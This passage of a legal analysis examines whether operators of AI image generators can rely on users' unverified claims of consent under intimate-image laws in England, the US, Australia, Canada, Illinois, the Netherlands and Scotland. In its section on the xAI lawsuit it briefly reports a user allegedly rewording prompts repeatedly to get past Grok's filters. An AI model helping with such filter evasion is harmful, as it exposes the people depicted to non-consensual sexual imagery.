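Under the rule about inputs, a system that receives "she's fine with it" knows that the user *said* the woman agreed, but it doesn't necessarily know that she did. If its chain of thought includes "the user says she consented, but I can't confirm this", the operator would have trouble presenting the user's message as proof of consent, although the note might also show that the system had considered the problem.

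The last approach does not depend on what the system believed. The Institute for Law & AI, which studies how law should govern AI, describes a related test that it calls the *Fictive Approach*, under which an AI agent's action violates a law if a human who took the same action would have violated it. To apply this to section 66E, we would imagine an employee who receives the photograph and message from a stranger and makes the nude picture without asking anything else. On the evidence discussed so far, that employee would usually lack a reasonable belief in the woman's consent.

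All of this concerns how people should design AI agents and what rules lawmakers might write for them. An English court cannot convict a model today, so any defendant other than the user would have to be the operator or someone who works there.

### The programmer's state of mind

A company has no mind of its own, so a court has to attribute a person's belief to it. That is fairly easy when an employee reads a request and decides to fulfil it. When software handles the whole request, the court may have to look at what a human believed long before the request arrived.

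The leading example is a contract case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which the Singapore Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that computers had made in April 2017. B2C2's software sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price, after a fault on Quoine's trading platform left almost no other offers there. Quoine's system had automatically placed the buy orders for two of its customers. Quoine wanted the trades cancelled, arguing that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew or should have known this.

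Nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the software's programmer, Mr Boonen, from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that nobody would accept such a price except by mistake, and whether he had set out to take advantage of that. He had put in the extreme price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He hadn't foreseen these events or planned to exploit them, so the trades stood.

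The majority said that knowledge of a *type* of mistake could be enough for Quoine to win. Boonen didn't have to foresee the exact mistake, because programmers "are not expected to be prophets". Lord Mance, who dissented, thought the court should consider what was happening when the trades took place. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have understood, and he thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

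A court could apply either approach to an image generator. Following the majority, it would look at whoever decided that the system should accept users' claims of consent, and ask what that person knew about how often users lie. Following Lord Mance, it would ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from this user's request.

The comparison has limits. *Quoine* was a contract dispute involving *deterministic* software, which always produced the same output from the same input, and Boonen had chosen the price himself. Kingsley Napley, a law firm that wrote about an earlier stage of the case, observed that the arguments would have been much harder to resolve if the computer had set its own price limits. An image model learns from examples, so nobody writes a rule for responding to "she's fine with it". But an operator does decide how to train the model, what its filters should block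 and what instructions to give it, and a court could examine the beliefs behind those decisions.

### Does a belief about users include a belief about her?

Suppose the person responsible for those decisions testifies that she believed users were generally honest about consent, and that the company therefore believed this woman had consented. She had never heard of the woman, and nobody at the company had read the message.

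Someone can hold a belief about a particular case without ever having thought about it. A hotel manager who has arranged for staff to change every bed each morning believes that the sheets in room 212 are clean, even if she has never given that room a thought, because her belief about all the rooms includes that one. If she thinks the staff change only most of the beds, she believes only that the sheets in room 212 are probably clean.

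An operator that obtained a recorded statement from every depicted person before making a picture would be in the first position. Its manager could say she believed that everyone in the pictures had agreed, and a court could then consider whether the checks made that belief reasonable. An operator that accepts users' bare assertions is in the second position at best. Its manager must know that some users lie, so she can believe that many of them tell the truth but not that the woman in a particular picture agreed.

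The manager decided in advance to act as if users' statements were true, which doesn't require believing any of them. A shop can likewise give refunds without a receipt and not believe every customer's story. The manager might object that people often form beliefs about individuals from generalisations. When a colleague says that his wife is a dentist, for example, a man believes him, even though he knows that some people lie about such things. But the man formed his belief on hearing the statement, and nobody at the operator heard the user's.

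Under section 66E, the prosecution can succeed by showing that the defendant had no belief in consent at all. An operator that is a creator therefore gains nothing by keeping its employees from seeing requests. If an employee read a request and believed the requester's claim of consent, the company would at least have a belief to rely on, though that belief would still have to be reasonable.

This lack of knowledge also makes prosecution harder. If nobody at the company had this woman in mind, it's hard to say that anyone there intentionally created a picture of her. A court might find that the company intended to fulfil every request, including this one. But if the court accepts such a general intention, the company could argue that a general belief in consent should be specific enough for its defence.

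The operator's argument has some force, but the two generalisations differ in scope. The intention to fulfil every accepted request covers this one, just as the hotel manager's belief about every bed covers the bed in room 212, but a belief that users are mostly honest does not cover every user. To match the intention, the operator would need to believe that all the users whose requests it fulfilled had consent, and that belief would be very hard to hold reasonably on their word alone.

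### Attribution through senior managers

*Attribution* is the set of legal rules that determine whose state of mind counts as a company's. For a long time, English prosecutors generally had to show that the offender was the company's "directing mind and will", usually a director or someone equally senior. But in large companies, more junior people make many of the relevant decisions.

Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 changed this for all offences on 29 June. Watson Farley & Williams' *Corporate Crime* (2026) quotes the new rule, under which an organisation commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The head of an image-generation product could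 easily qualify.

Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, stresses that a company is exposed to liability however good its compliance system is. A limited exception covers offences committed wholly outside the UK if the company would not have been guilty had it done the same thing itself.

But a senior manager must first commit the offence. Suppose the owner of a small undressing website makes a nude picture of a journalist to show customers what the site can do. He has committed the section 66E offence, and so has his company. Now suppose the product head at a large operator approves a rule that the system should accept users' assurances, and months later a stranger uses the system to make a nude picture of his girlfriend. Unless the product head "intentionally created" that picture, section 250 has no offence to attribute to the company.

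The wording also doesn't let prosecutors combine the product head's authority, an engineer's knowledge that users were lying and the model's output into a single offence. Section 250 doesn't help the operator's defence either, because it attributes a manager's *offence* to the company but has no provision for attributing a manager's innocent belief.

### Standards that don't require a mental state

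The difficulty of identifying a human state of mind behind each image is a reason for the law not to require one. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so a law based on intention may let the people who use them escape liability. They propose that the law could treat a program as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or hold the people who design, maintain and deploy it to an objective standard such as reasonable care.

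Ayres and Balkin base their main argument on the purpose of mental elements. The law often requires proof of what a person was thinking because a stricter rule might deter people from doing innocent or valuable things. Someone who feared punishment for every honest mistake about a politician, for example, might stop criticising politicians. A program has no liberty to protect and isn't frightened of anything, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the benefit of the same rule.

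They also argue that people should not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. That principle applies well to intimate images. If a studio employed artists to make nude images of customers' girlfriends on request, nobody would accept the excuse that the customers had all said the women consented. A company that replaces the artists with a model shouldn't be better off because it no longer employs anyone who could hold a belief.

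On this approach, the court would ask whether a reasonable operator would have released a system that relies on a user's word about consent when it makes nude pictures of real people. Ayres and Balkin think developers of language models have a similar duty regarding defamation. They argue that developers should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test their systems and update them as new problems appear, because they can foresee that some users will try to defame people. An operator can just as easily foresee that some users will lie about consent.

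Civil courts and regulators could adopt much of this. Criminal courts have less freedom because they have to apply the offence that Parliament wrote. Section 66E already sets an objective test for belief in consent, but the act of creation must be intentional. Under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, English criminal courts don't have to treat foreseeable consequences as intended, and they decide from all the evidence what the defendant intended.

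One can fairly object to applying Ayres and Balkin's idea to criminal law at all. A mental element protects the liberty of the defendant, who may be a software engineer or a small developer and is rarely the program itself. The fear of conviction can also deter people from building useful tools. Ayres and Balkin themselves say that humans are the real parties in these disputes. Their argument is therefore strongest when the defendant is a company and the result is compensation or a fine, and weaker when somebody might go to prison.

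### Helping a user to commit the offence

Even if the user is the only creator, the operator may be guilty of helping them. English law punishes people who aid or abet an offence, and *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult* expressly refers to people who commit the section 66E offence by aiding or abetting it.

A user's unverified claim of consent is much more useful as a defence to someone who helps create an image than to the person who creates it. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that a helper must intend to assist the crime and must know any existing facts that make the conduct criminal. For section 66E, one of those facts is that the woman does not consent. An employee who sincerely believed the user's claim would not know this, even if the belief was unreasonable. If the employee were the creator, they would also need reasonable grounds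 for believing that she consented.

So the outcome could depend on what "creates" means. Suppose an employee at a small image service reads "she's fine with it", believes it without a second thought and tells the software to make the picture. If that makes him a creator, he is likely to be convicted because he was careless, but if he only helped the user create it, he may be acquitted because he honestly believed she consented.

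If no employee read the message, prosecutors would have to rely on what people at the company knew in general. Someone there may know that some users lie, but knowing that some will misuse a service is different from intending to help one of them do it. Prosecutors would have a better case against an undressing website whose owner knew that almost nobody in the pictures had consented and designed the service for that use.

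The Serious Crime Act 2007 also contains general offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which can apply even if the user never commits the crime. When a court considers whether someone did an act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime they merely believed would happen, it must disregard the requesting offence in section 66F. Parliament made no such exception for the creation offence in section 66E, so a person can still be guilty of assisting the creation of an image. Parliament has since addressed the tools more directly with a separate offence in section 66I.

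### What a user's promise can do

Operators often try to deal with this by contract. They may require a user to give a *warranty*, a promise that something is true, such as "I have the consent of everyone shown in my photographs". They may also require an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the operator's losses if somebody sues.

In July 2026 xAI tried to enforce such terms against one of its users. According to Deepfake Watch, a newsletter about synthetic media, the company sued Terry Harwood in a federal court in Texas on 14 July, alleging that he had opened accounts under false identities and kept rewording his prompts to get past Grok's filters. The case concerns sexual images of children as well as other non-consensual sexual images. A child's consent would be no defence, so the case can't show whether an operator may rely on a claim of consent.

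Masnick (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, reports that xAI wants Harwood to pay for the lawsuits it faces from his alleged victims. In its complaint, xAI relies on terms that forbid users to undress real people or put their likenesses in a sexual context. It also says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the American centre that handles reports of child sexual abuse material, resulting in at least 244 arrests. Masnick finds it odd for a company to sue someone for using its tool in a way the tool allowed.

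A contract gives the operator grounds to close the account of a user who lied and to claim money from him, though the claim is of little use if he can't pay. It can also help prosecutors, since a man who has just confirmed that he needs the woman's consent can't easily say that he never thought about it.

A user's warranty that the person depicted has consented can't give the operator a reasonable belief in consent. It repeats in legal language the same unverified claim the user makes in the chat, and someone willing to lie in a chat is unlikely to be more honest when accepting terms of service. An indemnity may even count against the operator, because it shows that the company expected some of these warranties to be false and had planned who would pay.

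The terms that xAI cites prohibit nudifying real people altogether. They don't ask users to promise that they have consent, and a user whose girlfriend had agreed would still break them. Such a rule helps an operator argue that it never intended to make these pictures. But the operator can't easily argue that it made one because it believed the woman had agreed, since its own rules would have forbidden the picture anyway. xAI also stresses that Grok refused Harwood repeatedly, but his alleged persistence doesn't help xAI much, because a safeguard that fails after enough attempts is weak protection against someone determined to get an image.

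The depicted person is usually not a party to the contract, so its terms cannot establish her consent. If she has her own account, its terms may affect her in other ways. Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexual images that she says Grok made of her. The Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review reports that xAI responded with a claim in Texas, alleging that she had broken the X user agreement by suing in New York. That claim concerns which court should hear her case, and accepting a website's terms does not amount to consenting to nude images.

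## What changes where the law asks for knowledge or recklessness instead?

Under section 66E, a person who sincerely believed in consent is still guilty if their reasons were poor. Several other countries require the prosecution to prove knowledge or recklessness. In those countries, it matters more whether the person believed an unverified assertion of consent, and less that the assertion was weak evidence.

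Suppose a man sends a small image service a clothed photograph of a woman, with the message "she's my girlfriend and she's fine with it". An employee reads the message, uses an AI model to make a nude version and posts it in the service's public gallery. The woman knew nothing about it. The posting matters because most of the offences discussed here cover sharing a picture, and few cover making one. The man knows that she never agreed, so his message can't help him under any of these rules, but the employee relied on it.

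### Knowledge

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to "knowingly publish a digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without that person's consent. A digital forgery is an intimate picture, made with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The prosecution must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the person depicted had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting what the picture shows, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 18 months for threatening to publish a forgery of an adult.

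The Act does not cover creation, so the employee would have committed no offence under it if he had made the picture and kept it on his own computer. The criminal provisions took effect as soon as the Act became law in May 2025, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* on Eric Goldman's blog.

Consent means "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. Silence doesn't meet that definition. Neither does a boyfriend's permission, because the consent has to come from the person in the picture. Under the Act, her consent to the creation of an intimate picture does not establish her consent to its publication. Even if "she's fine with it" were true, the employee would still need to know whether she had agreed to the picture appearing in the gallery.

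This definition is wider than the English one because it mentions misrepresentation. If the boyfriend had persuaded her to agree to publication by falsely promising that the service would blur her face, she would arguably not have consented, but the employee would not know about the lie.

Whether his ignorance would protect him from liability depends on which parts of the offence "knowingly" covers. Read literally, it applies only to the act of publishing a forgery, and the lack of consent is a separate condition with no mental state specified. The US Supreme Court interpreted similar wording in *United States v X-Citement Video* (1994). That statute punished anyone who knowingly shipped a sexual film "if" its production had involved a minor. The court extended "knowingly" to the performer's age, partly because the literal reading would have covered a shop that returned a customer's developed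 film without looking at it.

The same reasoning would require proof that the employee knew the woman had not consented. A prosecutor could answer that the employee differs from the shop because he knew he was posting a nude picture of a real woman. The prosecutor could also point to the Act's separate offence for real photographs, where Congress wrote "knew or reasonably should have known" about the subject's expectation of privacy. Congress evidently knew how to specify a level of fault, but it did not specify one for consent to a forgery. However, the Supreme Court usually presumes that a federal crime requires knowledge of the fact that makes the conduct criminal, and publishing an intimate picture of a willing adult is generally lawful. The Act therefore more likely requires knowledge that the subject did not consent.

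On that reading, the employee is not guilty if he believed the message, even if he had no good reason to. But a jury could still conclude from his poor reasons that he is lying about what he believed.

The Act also obliges online platforms to remove such pictures, and here an unverified assertion carries great weight. A woman who finds herself in the gallery can send the platform a signed request that identifies the picture and briefly states her good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform must take it down within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. The Act gives the uploader no right to delay removal by replying that she agreed, and it protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith but by mistake. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, notes that free-speech advocates fear misuse of the deadline. The difference in treatment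 still makes sense, because a platform can restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake but can't recall copies of an unlawful one. A complaint also gives the platform information it may not have had, and anyone there who reads it will find it hard to claim ignorance afterwards.

### When ignoring doubt becomes knowledge

A rule that requires knowledge gives people a reason not to find out. Courts have responded with the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which treats some people who avoid learning the truth as though they knew it.

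The leading American statement of wilful blindness is *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company, Pentalpha, bought one of SEB's fryers and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed anyone's patent, without telling him about the copying. He missed SEB's patent and concluded that the design did not infringe. The Supreme Court, borrowing from criminal law, held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it, and that Pentalpha had done both.

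The court deliberately set the standard for wilful blindness above recklessness. A reckless person knows only of a substantial and unjustified risk, which does not amount to knowledge. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge either, and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy.

At the image service, the doctrine would not cover an employee who thinks "this might be a lie" and posts the picture anyway. It could cover one who thinks "this is almost certainly a lie", starts writing to the woman, and deletes the draft because he doesn't want to hear her answer. An employee who is nearly sure the customer is lying and doesn't ask falls in between, because it is arguable whether not asking counts as a deliberate action. The most damaging fact about Pentalpha, though, was also a failure to say something.

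A company raises the same problem on a larger scale. In the earlier example, only 14% of the requesters who claimed consent actually had it. A manager who had seen that figure for her own service would believe there was a high probability that any given picture was made without consent. If she then switched off a confirmation message because too many women were answering no, her conduct would closely resemble Pentalpha's. If the service had never had a confirmation message, the prosecution would find it harder to identify what she did to avoid learning the truth.

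### The first American prosecutions

The early federal cases have not tested any of this. James Strahler, of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, had bombarded women with threats and sexual images, some real and some AI-generated. Investigators found more than 3,000 images on his devices. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, as well as to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Cole reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026. The other crimes probably account for most of the sentence, since publishing a forgery of an adult carries a maximum of two years.

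Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a report by Court Watch, a news site that follows court filings, on three successful federal prosecutions over manipulated images. Each offender had pursued several women. Neither article describes a dispute over whether a defendant knew the women had not consented. It is hard to see how someone who sends a woman a fake nude along with threats could claim not to know.

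Court Watch doubted that the Act would work as well against "more isolated and targeted" abuse, such as a single picture made by a former boyfriend or a classmate. Those are also the cases where the accused could most plausibly say he thought she had agreed. A couple may have exchanged real pictures for years, or joked about what an AI model might do with one. If prosecutors mostly choose defendants with many victims, American courts may not rule on a claimed belief in consent for some time.

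### Recklessness in Australia

Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* created the federal offence in section 474.17A of the Criminal Code. The offence applies to a person who transmits sexual material of an adult over a phone or internet service and knows that the adult does not consent to the transmission or "is reckless as to whether the other person consents". The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the sender also created or altered the material. Creation alone is not a federal offence. Bailie's survey, published in August 2026, lists the same offences and maximums.

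A person is reckless under the Code if they are aware of a substantial risk and cannot justify taking it. The Attorney-General's Department's official guide, *5.4 Recklessness*, explains that a substantial risk need not be more likely than not, and that in rape cases any risk the accused notices that the victim has not consented must count as substantial. The guide is older than the deepfake offence, but if courts took the same approach to images, a slight doubt about the customer's message would make the employee reckless, because he had no good reason to run the risk.

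A person is reckless only if he noticed the risk. The guide's example is a motorist who lights a cigarette while filling a car with petrol. Everyone knows this is dangerous, but the motorist probably wasn't thinking about it, and a person who isn't conscious of a risk is at most negligent. An employee who took the message at face value and saw no risk is therefore not reckless, even if almost anyone else would have been suspicious.

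The 2024 Act closes part of that gap for consent by defining recklessness to include "not giving any thought to whether or not the person is consenting". An employee who looked only at the photograph and posted a nude version, without thinking about whether the woman consented, is reckless. Slightly oddly, this puts him in a worse position than a colleague who read the customer's message, "she's fine with it", and believed it. The message gives the colleague a defence mainly because it made him think briefly about consent.

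This provision could be a problem for an automated service, where nobody thinks about the woman. A prosecutor would still have to show that the company transmitted the picture. When judging the company's state of mind, Australia's Code lets a court consider whether its *corporate culture* tolerated breaking the law, which is broader than the English rule about senior managers.

The Act also has an exception for transmissions that a reasonable person would consider acceptable, and the defendant has to point to some evidence that it applies. The court must consider, among other things, the relationship between the sender and the person depicted. The employee has no relationship with the woman, and receiving the customer's message doesn't create one.

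### What the Yeates case left undecided

William Yeates, a law student from Adelaide, was the first person prosecuted under these provisions. He took pictures of a young woman from her social media account, including her school graduation photograph, and used AI to turn them into degrading sexual images. He posted them on X and another website with offensive captions. According to The Queenslander's *‘I will heal’: deepfake porn survivor’s courageous vow* (2026), he was 18 at the time and pleaded guilty in April 2026. On 27 October Judge Anne Barnett sentenced him to two years and three months in prison, but suspended the sentence on a three-year good behaviour bond.

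A guilty plea admits every element of the offence, so the judge did not have to decide whether Yeates knew that the woman did not consent, was aware of a risk that she did not, or had never thought about it. Any of the three would have been enough to convict him, and the sentence does not show which it was.

The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) reports the judge's remark that Yeates "had come to believe, albeit irrationally" that he was in a relationship with the woman. That is not the same as believing that she agreed to have such pictures posted online, and the captions would have made the second belief very hard to credit. The English Court of Appeal said in *R v B* that a delusion cannot make a belief reasonable. But the Australian offence does not depend on whether the belief was reasonable, so a defendant whose delusion left him certain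 of the woman's consent might be neither knowing nor reckless. A trial might have had to consider this, but because Yeates pleaded guilty, the judge could treat his state of mind, along with diagnoses he received after his arrest, as a matter for the sentence.

### Recklessness in Canada

Section 162.1 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) makes it an offence to knowingly publish, transmit, sell or make available an intimate image while knowing that the person in it did not agree to this, or "being reckless as to whether or not that person gave their consent". The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison. The offence applied only to real recordings until 18 July 2026, when the Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) extended it to pictures made by any electronic means, including AI, that people are likely to mistake for a real recording.

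The section doesn't cover making the picture, although a service that returns it to the customer might "transmit" it or make it available. The section also lacks the reasonable-steps rule that applies to sexual assault in Canada, so the employee doesn't lose his defence just because he never tried to contact the woman.

Canadian courts take their definitions of recklessness and wilful blindness from *Sansregret v The Queen* (1985). A man broke into his former girlfriend's home at night and threatened her with a knife. To calm him down, she pretended that they might get back together, and he had sex with her. The trial judge found that he honestly believed she consented. But he knew that she had complained of rape after a similar break-in a few weeks before. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he had deceived himself to the point of wilful blindness and treated him as knowing the truth.

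The court said that a reckless person sees a risk and goes ahead, while a wilfully blind person realises that he needs to ask but doesn't, because he would rather not know. Wilful blindness in this sense is easier to prove than the American version, which requires a belief in a *high* probability that the fact is true. Suppose the same customer had earlier ordered a picture of the same woman with the note "my ex, let's ruin her week". A Canadian employee who remembered that order, saw that he ought to check and chose not to could be convicted as though he knew that she had refused. An employee who had forgotten the note would have a better argument, if the court believed him.

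### "Should have known" in Illinois and the Netherlands

Under some laws, a person can be convicted if they did not know that consent was missing but should have known. Illinois punishes people who share private sexual images if they knew or "should have known the person in the image had not consented", in the words of one judge's summary quoted by the local newspaper Shaw Local (2019). The Illinois Supreme Court considered the 2016 version of that offence in *People v. Austin* (2019).

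JOLT Digest's *People v. Austin* explains that nude photographs a neighbour had sent to Bethany Austin's fiancé appeared on her iPad because the couple shared an online account. After the engagement ended, she sent some of them to other people with a letter giving her side of the story. The trial court dismissed the charge against her after she argued that the law violated her freedom of speech, but the Illinois Supreme Court reinstated it by five votes to two. The decision leaves the "should have known" wording in place. Because the appeal was about free speech, the court did not have to decide what a person should know when someone assures them that the subject agreed.

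A defendant in Illinois could also challenge the wording under *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a state to prove at least recklessness before punishing someone for making a threat. The defendant could argue that sharing an image deserves the same protection. The state could reply that its law protects privacy and that a threat is a different kind of speech.

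"Should have known she had not consented" can produce a different result from the English test, although it sounds like the same test reversed. Suppose the employee knows that the couple make such pictures together but that she has refused twice this year, and the chances that she agreed to this one are about even. He can't reasonably *believe* that she agreed, so he would fail the English test. But it would be hard to say that he should have *known* she had not, so real uncertainty favours the defendant under the Illinois wording.

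The Dutch distribution offence depends instead on how the image was made. Bailie describes it as covering a person who "knew or reasonably should have known" that someone made the sexual image deliberately and without the consent of the person it shows. The maximum sentence is two years. A separate part covers people who know that publication would be harmful, and another offence, with a maximum of one year, covers making or possessing such an image. If the employee had only posted a picture that the customer made himself, a Dutch court applying the first rule would ask what the employee should have realised about how it was made. A message such as "she's happy for you to post it" would be irrelevant unless it also suggested that she had agreed to the picture being made.

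### Scotland's reasonable-belief defence

Scotland's current offence, in the Abusive Behaviour and Sexual Harm (Scotland) Act 2016, combines two kinds of fault. The person who discloses an intimate image must have intended to cause fear, alarm or distress, or been reckless about causing it. They still have a defence if the woman consented or they reasonably believed she did. Once the accused raises this defence with some evidence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

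The customer's message is some evidence that the employee believed there was consent, although a court may find that belief unreasonable. It may also help him argue that he never foresaw distress, because people don't usually expect a picture to upset someone who is fine with it. A Scottish court could reject his belief as unreasonable and still acquit him on the ground that he didn't foresee distress.

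The Act also has a gap for AI. The Scottish Women's Rights Centre's *Fake Images, Real Crime* says the Act covers altered photographs and films but not entirely computer-generated images. If the employee's model altered a real photograph of the woman, the offence could apply. If it generated an entirely new picture that looked like her, the offence might not apply, even though she would notice no difference.

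The Scottish Government has consulted on new offences of creating or requesting an intimate image. Bailie describes the government's approach as similar to the one in England and Wales. If Scotland follows that model, the employee could no longer rely on the fact that he expected no distress, and his case would depend on whether it was reasonable for him to trust the customer.

### Should the law require any fault about consent?

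An offence has *strict liability* for a fact if the prosecution need not prove any fault about it. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an academic article, proposes a strict-liability offence of creating intimate deepfakes. It responds to the British government's abandoned plan for an offence that depended on the creator's motive. Under that plan, a defendant could have escaped conviction by calling the picture a hobby or art, and the article argues that prosecutors would have struggled to prove otherwise. It also argues that making the image is itself a form of sexual violence, and that a digital file, unlike a fantasy, can leak. It therefore proposes that liability depend on whether the woman consented, which it describes as the usual standard for sexual offences.

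That description is ambiguous, because English rape law excuses a reasonable belief in consent. If the proposal is to match other sexual offences, section 66E already achieves most of it, because Parliament dropped the motive requirement. If "strict liability" has its usual meaning, the employee is guilty if the court finds that the woman did not consent, even if he had been careful. The article does not discuss mistaken belief in consent, so it is unclear which meaning is intended.

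There is a reasonable case for the stricter version. Nobody has to make a nude picture of another person, and anyone unsure about consent can choose not to. Few would mind if people became too cautious about making these pictures, so the usual objection to strict liability, that it frightens people away from useful activities, has less force here. The woman pictured can do nothing to prevent a stranger's mistake. English law already disregards belief in consent when someone shares an intimate image to humiliate the person in it.

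The reply is that serious crimes should require fault. The Attorney-General's Department's guide starts from the principle that a person should be guilty only if they were consciously aware of what made their conduct criminal, and says that exceptions need a justification. For the offence of sharing to humiliate, the intention to humiliate justifies an exception. There is no comparable justification for convicting the photographer in the earlier example, who trusted messages that his friend's former partner had forged from her account. A conviction would give a careful person a criminal record for a sexual offence, and it is not obvious what he should have done differently, other than refuse to make such pictures for anyone.

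Applied literally, however, the guide's principle would also rule out section 66E, because that offence convicts people who never noticed the risk. Australia's version of strict liability is a compromise. Prosecutors do not have to prove a state of mind, but a defendant who considered the facts and made a reasonable mistake about them is not guilty. An offence like that would convict the employee who trusted a stranger's message and acquit the photographer. This is close to what section 66E already does, and it seems fairer than treating the two men alike. A civil court could still order the photographer to delete the picture.

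The table below assumes that the woman did not consent and that the other elements of the offence are present. Warning signs might include a request not to tell her or a note about getting revenge.

| What the prosecution must prove about consent | Employee has only the customer's assertion | Employee has the assertion and warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (US federal offence, on the likelier reading) | Not guilty if he believed it, however weak his reasons | Guilty if he knew the truth or was wilfully blind; mere suspicion is not enough |
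| Recklessness (Australia, Canada) | Not guilty if he considered consent and saw no risk | Guilty if he noticed the signs and went ahead |
| Should have known (Illinois) | Uncertain, and real doubt favours him | Probably guilty, even if he missed the signs |
| No reasonable belief (England; a defence in Scotland) | Usually guilty, because the assertion alone is weak support | Almost certainly guilty |
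| No fault (strict liability in the usual sense) | Guilty, though his sentence may be lighter | Guilty |

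## Can an operator rely on users' assertions under the laws aimed at image generators?

Operators generally can't rely on users' assertions under the laws aimed at image generators. The offences discussed so far concern a particular picture, so a court has to consider what somebody knew or believed about the woman in it. In 2026, lawmakers in Britain, the European Union and Minnesota also began to regulate the tools. Under these newer laws, an operator can be liable for how its system works, even if nobody at the company has heard of the woman and its staff sincerely trust their users.

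Suppose a company runs a website that turns photographs of clothed adults into nude pictures. Users must tick a box marked "The person in this photo has agreed" before each picture is made. The company advertises to couples, and its owner honestly believes that most customers tell the truth. That belief might matter if prosecutors charged the company under section 66E over one of the pictures, but it matters very little under the new British offence.

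### What counts as a generator in British law

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, with effect from 29 June 2026. A person commits an offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence can cover a phone app, a downloadable model or a website that generates images on its own servers. Offering to supply such a thing is an offence even if nobody makes an image with it.

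The definition of a generator covers anything for creating purported intimate images of a person, or for facilitating their creation. It doesn't mention consent, so it includes even a tool designed for willing couples. Consent becomes relevant only if the defendant tries to prove a defence.

The prosecution must prove that a reasonable person, taking all the circumstances into account, would consider that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. The defendant's view of the product isn't decisive. If a company called its app a "body visualiser", a reasonable person would still take into account its sample pictures, its adverts and a button marked "undress".

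At this stage the tick-box helps the prosecution, because a company has no reason to ask whether the person in a photograph has agreed to appear naked unless its product will show them naked.

General-purpose systems are harder to classify. A service that makes birthday cards and refuses to undress real people is not "for" making intimate images, even if someone occasionally gets past its filter. Similarly, a department store that sells kitchen knives does not supply them for killing people. The answer could change if the operator learned that thousands of people were using the service to undress their colleagues, left the feature running and advertised its popularity.

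Suppose an operator adds a nude mode to its birthday-card service and lets users apply it to a photograph of a real person if they say that person agreed. A reasonable person could well conclude that the operator supplies that mode for making purported intimate images, whatever else the service does. An operator that prohibits such images altogether and enforces the rule has a better argument that it supplies no generator.

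The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (15 October 2026) is non-statutory guidance for chief officers of police on sections 66I to 66L. It may influence which operators the police investigate, but it doesn't change the offence. A court would still have to decide whether a general image model was a generator and whether a tick-box was an adequate safeguard.

### Proving "all reasonable steps"

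Under section 66I, a person who has supplied a generator has a defence if they prove, ordinarily on the balance of probabilities, that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use for making images without consent. This differs from section 66E, under which the prosecution has to disprove a reasonable belief in consent.

An operator might argue that this burden conflicts with the presumption of innocence. In 2004 the House of Lords considered two defences that defendants had to "prove". It held that a defendant using the terrorism defence only had to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, but that a defendant using the drink-driving defence still had to prove it. Section 66I looks more like the drink-driving defence, because an operator knows what safeguards it built and can easily show them to the court.

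The wording of section 66I is also much stricter than that of section 66G, under which a defendant can have a reasonable belief without taking any steps. The section 66I defence fails if the operator omitted even one reasonable step.

The company in the example therefore has to show that it could not reasonably have done more than provide the tick-box. That would be very difficult, because some companies that copy voices or make avatars already require a recorded statement from the person they are copying, and the website could have limited its customers to pictures of themselves. The company cannot rely on its owner's trust in the customers, because the defence depends on what the company did.

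Parliament has dealt with a similar problem in online knife sales. A shop that sells a knife to a child can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions, but the Offensive Weapons Act 2019 added conditions for remote sales. One is that the seller had an age-checking system likely to stop people under 18 from buying, which a box marked "I am over 18" would hardly do. Section 66I sets no such minimum for consent checks, so a court has more freedom, but it is hard to see why a customer's word about somebody else's consent should count for more than his word about his own age.

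The better reading of the defence is that an operator may offer nude pictures of consenting adults but must do everything reasonable to prevent images made without consent. A prosecutor could go further and argue that refusing to make nude pictures of real people is itself a reasonable step, and the most effective one. If that were right, no service for consenting adults could use the defence, because every such service makes these pictures. Parliament wrote a defence about preventing images "without the person's consent", which suggests that it expected some consensual services to qualify.

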